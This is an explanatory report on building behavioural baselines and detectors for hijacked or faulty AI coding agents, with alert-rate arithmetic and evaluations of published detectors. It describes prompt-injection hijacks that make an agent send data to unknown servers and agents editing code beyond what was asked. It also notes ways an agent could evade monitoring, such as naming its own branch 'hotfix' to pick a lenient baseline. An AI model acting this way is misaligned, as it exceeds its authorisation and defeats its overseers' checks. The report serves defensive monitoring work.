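Suppose the developer asked the invented agent for a feature, but instructions planted in a web page hijacked it, and it ran several scripts and sent data to an unknown server. A classifier that reads the trace would label the session "incident repair" because of its many shell and network calls. The divergence would fall from 0.116 bits to 0.010, and the session would look normal, since the label came from the misconduct itself. Choosing whichever baseline fits best has the same flaw, because it always gives the session its lowest possible score.

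This can happen without an attacker. Across 20,574 sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which an agent's work departed from what the developer wanted and the developer objected. In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request, for example by treating a question as permission to change the code. Those edits would stand out if the task were labelled from the developer's question, but they would look ordinary if it were labelled "feature work" from the agent's actions.

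Anthropic's task labels have the same weakness if a team uses them for detection. The model assigned the labels from whole transcripts, including what Claude did. When Anthropic checked them against automatic records of activity, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. That agreement is reassuring in a survey of how people use Claude Code, but in a detector it would mean that the label already reflects the behaviour the detector is supposed to judge.

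The label used for scoring should therefore come from information that existed before the agent acted, stored where the agent cannot change it. A second label, based on the agent's actions, is still useful to compare with the first. If the developer asked for a feature but the session looks like incident repair, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. Many mismatches will be innocent, since work on a feature can uncover a fault that needs fixing at once.

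### Where the label can come from

| Source | Advantage | How it can be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Closest to what the person authorised | Vague, covers several tasks, or changes partway through |
| Ticket | Somebody chose its category before the work began | No ticket for quick jobs, wrong or outdated category, or text that outsiders or the agent can edit |
| Repository | Nearly always known and hard to fake | Identifies the place but not the kind of work |
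| Branch (a separate line of changes to the code) | A name such as "hotfix" is easy for software to read | Vague or reused name, or a branch that the agent created itself |

The repository doesn't show which kind of work the invented agent is doing, because both kinds happen in the same one. The branch is useful only if the team records it at the start of the session. Otherwise, an agent that can create branches can choose its own baseline by naming one "hotfix".

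The request is probably the best starting point for identifying a new task, but it is hard to classify. Baumann and colleagues labelled each prompt from its text alone, which avoids inferring the task from the conduct being judged, but 31.5% of the prompts ended up as "other". Two people agreed on only 68 of 90 labels, and the best model matched the final human labels in 76 of 100 cases.

Errors at that rate would distort the baseline of the rarer task most. Suppose 24% of the invented agent's feature sessions and 24% of its incident repairs got the wrong label. About 58 sessions would then carry the label "incident repair", but only 15 of them would be real incident repairs. If sessions were equally long, the network share in this baseline would be 3.6% instead of 11%, and an incident repair would look suspicious again. Earlier messages from the user could help to classify a vague request,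 but using the agent's own summary of its work would make the label circular again.

A request can also change during a session. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as changing the overall goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the other sessions. The team can handle this by labelling each request separately, so that a label can change in response to a new message from the developer but not in response to the agent's actions.

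Another clue is how the agent was launched. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), cloud agents that open pull requests lean towards new features, while agents that save changes directly to the code lean towards fixing bugs. The study attributes this mainly to how people deploy the agents rather than to the products themselves. It also cautions that its task shares, which are based on keyword labels, are not comparable with those from another dataset, where a language model assigned labels from pull-request titles. If a team changed its labelling method, its task mix could suddenly appear to change. Titles are also problematic as labels for detection because the agent may have written them after doing the work.

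Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Anthropic tested tickets or branch names. A team that wants to rely on either could have people check about a hundred sessions by hand, without seeing the agent's actions.

### How finely to divide the work

Incident repair can mean anything from restarting a program to restoring lost invoices, so a team might want to divide it into narrower types, but each type would have few past sessions for comparison. If the invented agent ran two sessions a week and one in ten was an incident repair, collecting 20 repair sessions would take almost two years. With only 20, the team could not show that a new session was rarer than about one in 21. Dividing the 20 into five types would leave an average of four sessions in each.

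Splitting data can weaken the evidence, as Tang and colleagues' results show. Five of the problems they tracked became more or less common over time. To check whether this was only because command-line sessions made up a growing share of the data, they repeated the analysis separately for command-line and code-editor sessions. All five trends kept their direction in both groups, but only one was statistically significant in both.

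The problem remains when software finds the classes. When Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by the similarity of their wording, 20 topics covered 47.6% of them and the rest did not fit any topic. A detector built on those topics would have no matching baseline for about half of all prompts.

Very narrow task classes can also make labels circular again. A class called "incident repair with many calls to an unfamiliar server" might contain only the session under investigation, which would then look normal because it is compared only with itself.

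A few broad classes are a better starting point, and a class with little data can also use data from the cohort. With the formula for new agents and *k* again equal to 20, half of the invented agent's incident baseline would come from its own 20 incident repairs and half from its peers' incident repairs. The team should divide a class further only if the narrower baselines predict later harmless sessions more accurately.

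## What happens when the model or its software changes?

An agent's behaviour can change when the company behind it replaces the model or alters the harness, even if the agent's developer, repository and tasks stay the same. This would be another innocent explanation for the invented agent's extra shell and network calls. Such changes disturb a baseline more when the agent's behaviour strongly reflects its model and software.

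### How recognisable a model is

The classifier that Oderinwale trained to recognise agents by their actions had to distinguish successive models in the same family as well as competing products. Seven of the ten agents ran in the same harness, SWE-agent. Of these, four used different generations of Claude, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4, two used versions of GPT-4, and one used a smaller model trained on runs by Claude 3.7. Claude 4 was among the easiest to recognise, and about 60% of its steps went from reading one file to reading another. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to tell apart.

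Oderinwale also compared the agents' mixes of actions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.518 bits between generations of the same model family and 0.533 bits between two harnesses running the same model. This suggests that the harness matters about as much as the model, but only Claude 3.5 appears in two harnesses, and one of them, Agentless, takes it through a fixed routine of 13 steps. Two ordinary harnesses would probably differ less.

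These generations were months apart. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness*, tested versions released closer together. Their method, LIDAR, is for customers who suspect that a service is running a different model from the one it advertises. The agent does three small coding tasks, each in two variants. One task shows whether the agent checks its own edit, another how it reacts when a test run fails temporarily, and the third whether it follows the instructions or an outdated test that contradicts them. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with 15 earlier sets of runs from each known model.

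LIDAR picked the right model out of 24 in 91.4% of trials in the OpenCode harness, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. The models came from eight families and included close relatives such as GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Identifying only the family and guessing among its members would give the right answer a third of the time, so LIDAR clearly separates versions of the same model line.

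The method was less reliable when the model might be one it had never seen, as could happen after an unannounced update. It mistook the model for a familiar one in 12–15% of trials with unfamiliar models, and it correctly identified the model in only 71–76% of trials with familiar ones. A team running the check weekly would therefore get a false alarm about one week in four. The method also needed separate reference data for each harness.

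Classifiers of pull requests have so far only told one product from another. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) identified which of five products wrote each of 33,580 pull requests, mainly from habits such as writing multi-line commit messages. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 97.2%. Codex wrote 65% of the requests, which raised that average, and the classifier found only 57% of Claude Code's. Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), removed product names and signatures and still scored 96%, or 84% if every product counted equally. The first study left open whether such fingerprints last as the products change.

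### The complaint about Claude Code

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page as issue 42796, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" (VibeCodeHQ, *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*). According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik did the data analysis. He also posted the report, which Claude wrote from his logs, separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

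The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects between 30 January and 1 April.

| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The agent had previously studied the code before changing it, but now it began making changes almost at once. Laurenzo and Vanik attributed this to a cut in reasoning, the text that the model produces before it acts. They estimated from a field in the logs that the typical length of this text had fallen by 67% by late February.

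The fall in reading is large, but the starting period is a poor baseline. It lasted two weeks, and its percentages imply only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. The ratio was also unstable at the start, dropping from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, which is proportionally a bigger fall than the one from 6.6 to 2.0. Some early records may also be missing, because the report lists only 1,498 model requests for all of February, while its other figures imply roughly 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February.

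The work changed as well. The report describes one to three simultaneous sessions on two subsystems in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. However, PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo as saying that her team had a "very consistent" work environment. Sub-agents made 26% of the model requests in March, but the report does not give a separate ratio for them. A different mix of tasks or more work by sub-agents could explain part of the fall.

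TechRadar also repeated the audit's count of how often the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. A script caught this behaviour 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik had written the script in response to such incidents, so the earlier count is probably zero only because nobody was recording them.

### Three changes around the model

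Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System-prompt line limiting the length of text | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

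The effort setting controls how much the model reasons. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Most users kept the new default, but enough users complained that Anthropic reversed the change.

The caching bug came from an attempt to make sessions cheaper to resume after a break of more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but instead did so on every later turn. This left the model with hardly any record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug also stopped stored input from being reused, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

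The system-prompt line was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

None of the three changes altered the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. If a team had recorded only the name "Opus 4.6" with each session, its records would have shown no change. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

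### Where the two accounts disagree

According to both accounts, Claude Code got worse from early March, partly because it reasoned less. But most of the fall in file reads came before any of Anthropic's three changes. The weekly ratio fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic changed the default effort. The caching bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the system-prompt line was added after the logs ended.

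Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered the GitHub issue and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News. He said a new setting hid the model's reasoning from users but did not reduce it. The setting also kept the reasoning out of locally stored logs, so a program analysing those logs could count hidden reasoning as absent.

That is a fair objection to conclusions drawn from the blank logs of mid-March. But it doesn't explain the shorter reasoning in late February, when all the text was still visible, or the fall in reads, since the tool calls stayed in the logs.

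Cherny's reply also named a change that fits the February dates better. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began using "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how long to reason instead of working to a fixed budget. In another comment, again as bcherny, he discussed a different user's sessions, which had all run at high effort. The turns where the model invented facts contained no reasoning, and he said this pointed to adaptive thinking allotting too little. In the replies, one user said that turning adaptive thinking off made a huge difference, while another reported still getting poor results.

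Anthropic's April account does not mention adaptive thinking or address complaints, reported by InfoQ (2026), that Claude Code was delegating sub-agents' work to Haiku, a cheaper model.

Adaptive thinking is the most plausible explanation for the February fall, but the logs cannot confirm it because a new model arrived at about the same time. A self-history baseline would probably have flagged Vanik's sessions, and the flag would have been correct because the agent's behaviour had changed. But the baseline could not have shown whether the cause was the model, a setting, a bug or Vanik's new projects.

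### What to store with each session

To narrow down the cause, the team needs a record of everything that could have changed. This record should include at least the model, harness version, reasoning settings, permission mode and list of tools. The AEBA draft provides for signed deployment records, which would make it harder to disguise misconduct as an upgrade.

Some of these can vary within a session, so one entry per session is not enough. According to Cherny's reply, a Claude Code user can set the effort in a settings file or with a command, or raise it for a single turn by typing a keyword. Sub-agents may also run on a different model from the main agent. The team should therefore record the model and effort with every request.

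The record of each session should include both the model the user requested and the model that answered, because the two can differ. Anthropic has added a warning to Claude Code that appears when a newer model automatically replaces the requested one.

The system prompt is harder to track, because the provider can change it in an update without changing the user's settings. Vanik inspected Claude Code's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the provider. A team could do the same and store a hash of the system prompt, a short code that changes whenever the text does. This would have detected the change to the system prompt on 16 April, but not the caching bug.

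### When to start a new baseline

Coding agents change too fast for each version to have its own baseline. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 2.1.113 of Claude Code on 17 April and version 2.1.114 a day later. Version 2.1.101, which fixed the caching bug, came out on 10 April, and by 20 April the version was 2.1.116. The version number went up by 15 in those ten days, while an agent that runs two sessions a week would have run about three.

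Most of these updates don't need a new baseline. Version 2.1.114 fixed a crash in a permission dialog, which should have little effect on which tools the agent chooses. The team can pool sessions from different versions until the model, default settings, system prompt or tool list changes, or until tests show that the agent behaves differently.

Some updates affect only one measured feature. In November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that certain calls to external tools move to the background immediately. These calls might appear to finish sooner, so the team would need a new baseline for timing but could keep the old one for files and servers.

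### Replaying fixed tasks

To find out whether an update changes behaviour, the team can run the old and new versions on the same tasks, starting from identical copies of the code. Any difference must then come from the update or from chance.

The number of runs depends on the size of the change. To detect a difference *d* four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

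16 × *s*² / *d*²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose the invented agent's shell share has a standard deviation of 0.10 on these tasks. Detecting a rise of 0.11 would take about 13 runs of each version. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% would take about 3,000. Comparing results task by task would reduce both numbers, but fixed tasks will usually reveal a large change in behaviour long before a small loss of quality.

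Tests also miss faults that they don't trigger. The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it got past Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get. A customer's tests should use the exact version and settings that its developers use, and include a session that resumes after a long break.

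Fixed tasks can also help find the cause of a change. The team can restore one old setting at a time, rerun the tasks and see whether the old behaviour returns, much as Anthropic did with the lines of its system prompt. Running the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off would have been a better test of the February fall than further analysis of the logs.

### Upgrading some agents first

In a staged release, the company upgrades some of its agents and leaves similar ones on the old version, then compares the two groups to see how the update affects real work.

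Suppose the company had upgraded the invented agent and 15 of its 30 peers shortly before the latest session. The table shows how much the shell share then changed. All these figures are invented.

| Agents | Change in shell share |
|---|---|
| 15 peers on the old version | +0.01 |
| 15 upgraded peers | +0.12 |
| The invented agent, also upgraded | +0.17 |

The peers on the old version show what would have happened without the release. Subtracting their change from that of the upgraded peers gives the effect of the release:

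0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The invented agent's shell share rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and subtracting the upgraded peers' rise leaves the part that neither the release nor the general trend explains:

0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05

If the upgraded peers' individual changes had a median absolute deviation of 0.04, the robust z-score for the remaining 0.05 would be 0.05 / (1.4826 × 0.04), or about 0.8, which is unremarkable. A single session of 100 calls would vary by about 0.05 by chance, even if the calls were independent. The 12 calls to an unknown server remain unexplained.

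With 15 agents in each group, the 95% range for the estimate of 0.11 is roughly 0.07 to 0.15 if individual changes vary equally in both. The estimate also assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the upgrade. This is reasonable if the company picks the agents to upgrade at random, but not if developers volunteer, because people who want the new version may also be starting new projects. Agents that share files should go in the same group, since Vaid's experiments show that agents can copy what they find in one another's work.

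A change in behaviour attributed to the release can still be harmful, so somebody should review it before the remaining agents get the new version.

A short trial is also likely to miss rare faults. At two sessions a week each, the 15 upgraded peers would run 30 sessions in the first week. That is enough to show a large shift in tool use, but a fault that affects one session in 100 would have a 26% chance of appearing at least once.

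### What a reset costs

After a major change, much of the agent's history no longer describes its normal behaviour. If that history is discarded, the agent, like a new one, has no history of its own to compare sessions against. Claude Code introduced Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, about ten weeks later. An agent that ran two sessions a week and started a new history with each model would have only about 20 sessions by the next reset, too few to show that a session is very unusual.

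Large deviations are common after an upgrade, so analysts may dismiss them. An attacker who knew the release date could exploit this. Hijacked sessions could also contaminate the new baseline.

The team can avoid discarding everything. The list of servers and directories the agent has used is still informative after a change of model. For tool shares, the team can adjust the old baseline by the change seen in the upgraded peers. The invented agent's expected shell share would become 0.18 + 0.12, or 0.30. As new sessions come in, the formula for agents with short histories can combine them with this adjusted figure. With *k* = 20, five new sessions averaging 0.35 would give

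(5 × 0.35 + 20 × 0.30) / 25 = 0.31

Adjusting an agent's baseline by adding or subtracting the change seen in its peers works badly for rare calls. If the upgraded peers' share of network calls fell from 0.06 to 0.03, subtracting 0.03 from an agent's share of 0.02 would give a negative number. It would be more sensible to halve the agent's share to 0.01, since the peers' share also halved.

### Changes nobody announces

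All of this is easier when the team knows the date of the change. Anthropic said that it had listed the lower effort setting in the changelog and that Claude Code had displayed a pop-up about it, but many users complained that the company had not highlighted the change (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). A provider also can't announce a bug it doesn't know about.

Gradual releases by the provider can also mix two configurations in one baseline. The setting that hid Claude's reasoning affected 1.5% of the reasoning passages in Vanik's logs on 5 March, 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and over 99% by 10 March, so his records were mixed for most of that week. Anthropic now plans more gradual releases for changes that could reduce quality. This should limit the damage from a bad change, but customers who cannot tell which configuration each session had will have mixed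 baselines for longer.

Replaying the fixed tasks every week gives some protection. If the results shift but the team's records show no change, the provider has probably altered something. If the results stay steady while the behaviour of the company's agents shifts, the cause is more likely to be new work or misconduct, though it could also be a fault that the tasks don't trigger, like the caching bug.

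One odd result does not show that the model has changed, because LIDAR often failed to recognise familiar models. If errors occurred independently in 27% of checks, three in a row would happen about 2% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, because some models may be consistently harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a dishonest provider could recognise the test tasks and send only those to the advertised model.

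Once repeated checks suggest an unannounced change, the team can record its approximate date and treat later sessions as coming from a new version. The old baseline should stay in use alongside the new one until someone finds out what changed.

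## How many alerts would be right?

New tasks, new models and software updates set off alerts about harmless sessions. When harmful sessions are rare, these false alerts can easily outnumber the true ones.

### The arithmetic of rare problems

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful or faulty. Its detector flags 80% of the bad sessions and 1% of the rest. That gives 8 true alerts (80% of 10) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so about 7% of the alerts are right.

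In general,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the prevalence, *d* is the detection rate (the share of bad sessions that the detector flags) and *f* is the false-positive rate.

Reducing *f* helps much more than raising *d*. Catching all ten bad sessions would raise precision only to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 14%. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one in 1,250 harmless sessions.

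The same reasoning applies to a single clue. The odds that a session is bad once the clue appears are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more common the clue is in bad sessions than in harmless ones. The invented agent's latest session made 12 calls to a server that neither it nor any of its peers had contacted before. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 0.2% of the company's harmless sessions and 40% of hijacked ones make ten or more calls to such a server. The clue is then 200 times as common in hijacked sessions. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:5, a probability of 17%.

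That is easily enough to justify checking the session, but it is still probably harmless. The 40% is the least reliable number in the calculation because a company has hardly any hijacked sessions to learn from, whereas it can count how often its harmless sessions contact new servers.

A larger company has more alerts to check, even if precision stays the same. If the invented company's 600 agents each run two sessions a week, the same rates give about 12 false alerts and one true one a week, which one person could check in a morning. At 10,000 sessions a day, they would give over 100 alerts a day.

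### How strict a threshold can be

A team could cut false alerts by raising the threshold, but the length of an agent's history limits the reduction. Suppose an agent has 200 past sessions, and the team flags a new session only if it is more extreme than all of them. A harmless new session is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the rule will still flag one harmless session in 201, or about 0.5%. If the company with 10,000 sessions a day used this rule for every agent, it would still get about 50 false alerts a day.

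Thresholds near this limit are also unreliable. If the rule flags a session that is more extreme than all but one of the past 200, the false-positive rate should average 1% across agents. But each agent's rate depends on which extreme sessions happen to be in its history, and could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%.

A team that wants rarer alarms has to pool data from several agents. An agent would need 9,999 past sessions to support a threshold of one in 10,000 on its own, which would take 96 years at two sessions a week. Thirty peers with 200 sessions each have 6,000 in total, enough for a threshold of about one in 6,000. The team first has to put the scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each agent's median from its scores. Extreme scores also need to be about equally common for all the agents, or the few agents with irregular work will produce most of the alerts. Counting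 past alerts by agent would show whether this is happening.

### Many checks on one session

The problem grows when software runs many checks on each session. If it runs 20 independent checks and each flags 1% of harmless sessions, the share of harmless sessions with at least one flag is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

At 10,000 sessions a day, that is about 1,800 false alerts. To keep the combined false alert rate at 1%, each check could flag only about one harmless session in 2,000, but 200 past sessions can only support a rate of about one in 200.

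Checks on the same session usually overlap, so the real total would probably be between 1% and 18%. Measuring it is better than assuming independence, as Ren and Ahn (2026) show in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* with records from a business-analysis agent. They randomly split its 1,136 users into two halves 4,000 times, each time comparing the halves on seven measures, including failures and response times. Since the halves differed only by chance, every alarm was false.

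With the usual cutoff of two standard errors, seven independent checks on independent data would raise at least one false alarm in about 28% of splits, but the actual figure was 98%. The calculation had treated each turn as independent, but turns from the same user tend to be alike, and a few heavy users can shift an average. When Ren and Ahn treated each user as a single unit and set new cutoffs using half of the splits, the checks raised at least one false alarm in 4.5% of the other half.

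The corrected test was much less sensitive. For an 80% chance of detection, the share of failed turns had to nearly double, rising 3.2 percentage points from its normal level of 3.6%, and response times had to rise by 46%. Ren and Ahn compared groups of users, not single sessions, but a team with baselines could use the same method, which requires only harmless data divided randomly by agent and no examples of attacks.

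### What standard tests hide

Most published tests of detectors for AI agents include many attacks, which avoids the problem that real attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations, including that of TraceAegis. In test sets with both good and bad sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the set. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on a second benchmark or data source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

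The researchers then ran their own tests, mainly on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 agent sessions written by a language model. The sessions cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In 5,536 of them, an attacker's planted instructions hijack the agent.

One detector combined a count of each tool's calls with ten features that don't name tools, such as session length and the variety of tools used. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would reach 1.

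A team can't work out from an AUROC of 0.879 how many of its alerts will be right. AUROC compares one attacked session with one harmless session, so it stays the same whether attacks make up half of all sessions or one in a million. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, depends on how common attacks are and on where the team sets the threshold.

Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, it caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so 80% of the alerts were correct. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% would be correct.

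A neural network that processed the tool calls in order did better, with an AUROC of 0.936. It flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions, but it caught just 68.2% of the attacks. At 2% prevalence, those rates give a precision of 0.238.

### Harmless sessions that look suspicious

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. AgentDrift includes some that are designed to resemble attacks. The combined detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions.

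| Harmless sessions in the test | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.117 |
| 27% suspicious-looking | 0.076 |
| Suspicious-looking only | 0.039 |

The detector and the number of attacks are the same in every row, but precision varies threefold. A vendor could therefore publish a flattering figure just by testing on easy sessions. A company whose agents often repair incidents or run authorised security tests should expect results closer to the bottom row.

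### New tools and a new benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested how well detectors work with unfamiliar tools. They measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in new sessions that use a tool already present in the data used to build the detector. They lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools during testing.

As coverage fell from 100% to zero, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657, and the neural network's rose from 0.045 to 0.737. At zero coverage, if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 3% of the combined detector's alerts would have been right, even if it had caught every attack. The main cause was that every session in training had included at least one familiar tool. When all the tool counts were zero, the detector's formula pushed every session towards being classified as an attack.

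When roughly half of the calls were to unfamiliar tools, the combined detector ranked sessions no better than a simpler one that ignored tool names, and it did worse when more than half were unfamiliar. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training prevented much of the damage to the neural network and kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

New tasks that used familiar tools made no measurable difference. That is encouraging, but these detectors had learned what attacks look like. A behavioural baseline measures how unfamiliar a session is, so it would probably react more strongly to new tasks.

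In the last test, detectors trained on AgentDrift failed on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of agents doing office, travel and banking tasks. Every one had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the runs do contain usable signals.

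The two benchmarks differ in many ways (tool coverage was only 7.5%, for example), and the researchers could not isolate the cause. But some of the detectors had clearly learned patterns that came from how the data were made. One that read the full text of each session scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift's training data, the word "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions and under 5% of attacked ones, which helps to separate them but has nothing to do with hijacking.

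One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did score at least 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, although Meta had evaluated it there before. It uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal that the user did not set. At 2% prevalence, most of its alerts would still be false. Its precision would be 0.096 with Llama 3.3. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift.

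These findings apply only partly to behavioural baselines, because all the trained detectors learned from labelled attacks. A self-history baseline does not, so it does not need to transfer between benchmarks. But the arithmetic of rare attacks applies to any detector, and baselines are also likely to have trouble with harmless work that looks suspicious and with unfamiliar tools, for example after a switch from Claude Code to Codex. The team should calculate coverage for each session and distrust the score when coverage is low.

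### Two tests with plenty of anomalies

Two of the audited detectors look for faulty runs more generally, which is closer to what a baseline does. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took successful agent runs, inserted errors and had a language model continue from there. The errors included wrong tool calls, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished. The dataset pairs each of 31,742 faulty runs with its original, so half of the 63,484 runs are anomalous. A small language model trained on 90% of the data had a precision of 82.9% and a recall (detection rate) of 82.5% on the rest.

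When trained on every kind of task except simulated physical ones, TrajAD did almost as well on those as a version trained on all five kinds. The same procedure created the errors for every kind of task, so the detector may have learned to recognise that procedure. This could explain why TrajAD transferred well when transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo failed.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a detector only on normal runs, 5,752 of them, much as one would build a baseline. The detector learned which plans suit which tasks and the usual order of steps, but Advani used artificial anomalies to choose the threshold. The test set contained 1,000 good runs and 4,822 anomalous ones (83%).

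Trajectory Guard's F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94 on the parts of the test set that mix good runs with artificially damaged ones. The other 3,986 anomalies came from two outside collections with no normal runs, where it caught 86% and 92%. We can't tell from those two figures whether it is useful, because a detector that flagged every run would score 100%. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. The median coding session in TraceLab, by comparison, has 25 tool calls.

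The table applies the precision formula to the published results. The TrajAD row assumes that its precision and recall both describe the faulty runs.

| Detector | Share of bad runs in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector, by Abbasi and colleagues | 50% | 80% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Neural network, by Abbasi and colleagues | 50% | 94% | 24% | 1.5% |
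| TrajAD | 50% | 83% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Trajectory Guard, on its larger mixed dataset | 44% | 95% | 33% | 2.4% |

Trajectory Guard does best, but its 33% is based on about 29 false alarms among 750 good runs. That figure would also apply to a company only if the company's real faults were as easy to spot as steps that a language model inserted.

### Tests of baselines themselves

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) comes closest to a labelled test of self-history baselines. AgentDojo runs contain only three to five tool calls, so Shavit joined 20 to 30 of them into each session. Twelve simulated users each had their own mix of email, calendar and file tasks. Each user's baseline came from 24 harmless sessions and covered tool use, argument variety and timing.

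The test covered three kinds of problem. In a takeover, another user's tasks replaced the original ones partway through a session. In a drift, the replacement was gradual. In a hijack, planted instructions caused some of the calls. Shavit set every detector to flag 5% of harmless calls, so flagging at random at the same rate would catch 5% of the bad ones.

| Detector | Takeover | Drift | Hijack |
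|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Baseline from earlier in the same session | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Check against a plan for the task | 5% | 5% | 76% |

The baselines did poorly. If 2% of calls came from hijacks, only 3% of the earlier-sessions baseline's flags would be right, barely better than the 2% expected from flagging calls at random.

The plan in the last row was a list of the tools the task should need, which a language model wrote from the user's request before the agent started. It was very good at exposing hijacks but useless against takeovers, because the new user's requests produced a new plan. For hijacks at least, the user's request seems to be a better reference than the agent's usual behaviour.

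The test may be unfair to baselines. The simulated users' work overlapped, and a single planted instruction changes very little in a window of 20 calls. None of the features recorded whether a recipient or address was new, although that information might have exposed some hijacks immediately. The test also included no peer cohort and no coding tasks.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested baselines in a simulated company with 200 employees and 23 software services but no AI agents. Baselines for each person, device, service and job found 56% of the attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, they found 7% of the attacks.

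Combining baselines with tuned rules, and treating people, devices and services as more suspicious when they were linked to suspicious ones, raised that to 71%. Much of this came from the rules, which found 52% on their own. The simulation also recorded every event and link perfectly, so Canale calls the positive results best cases.

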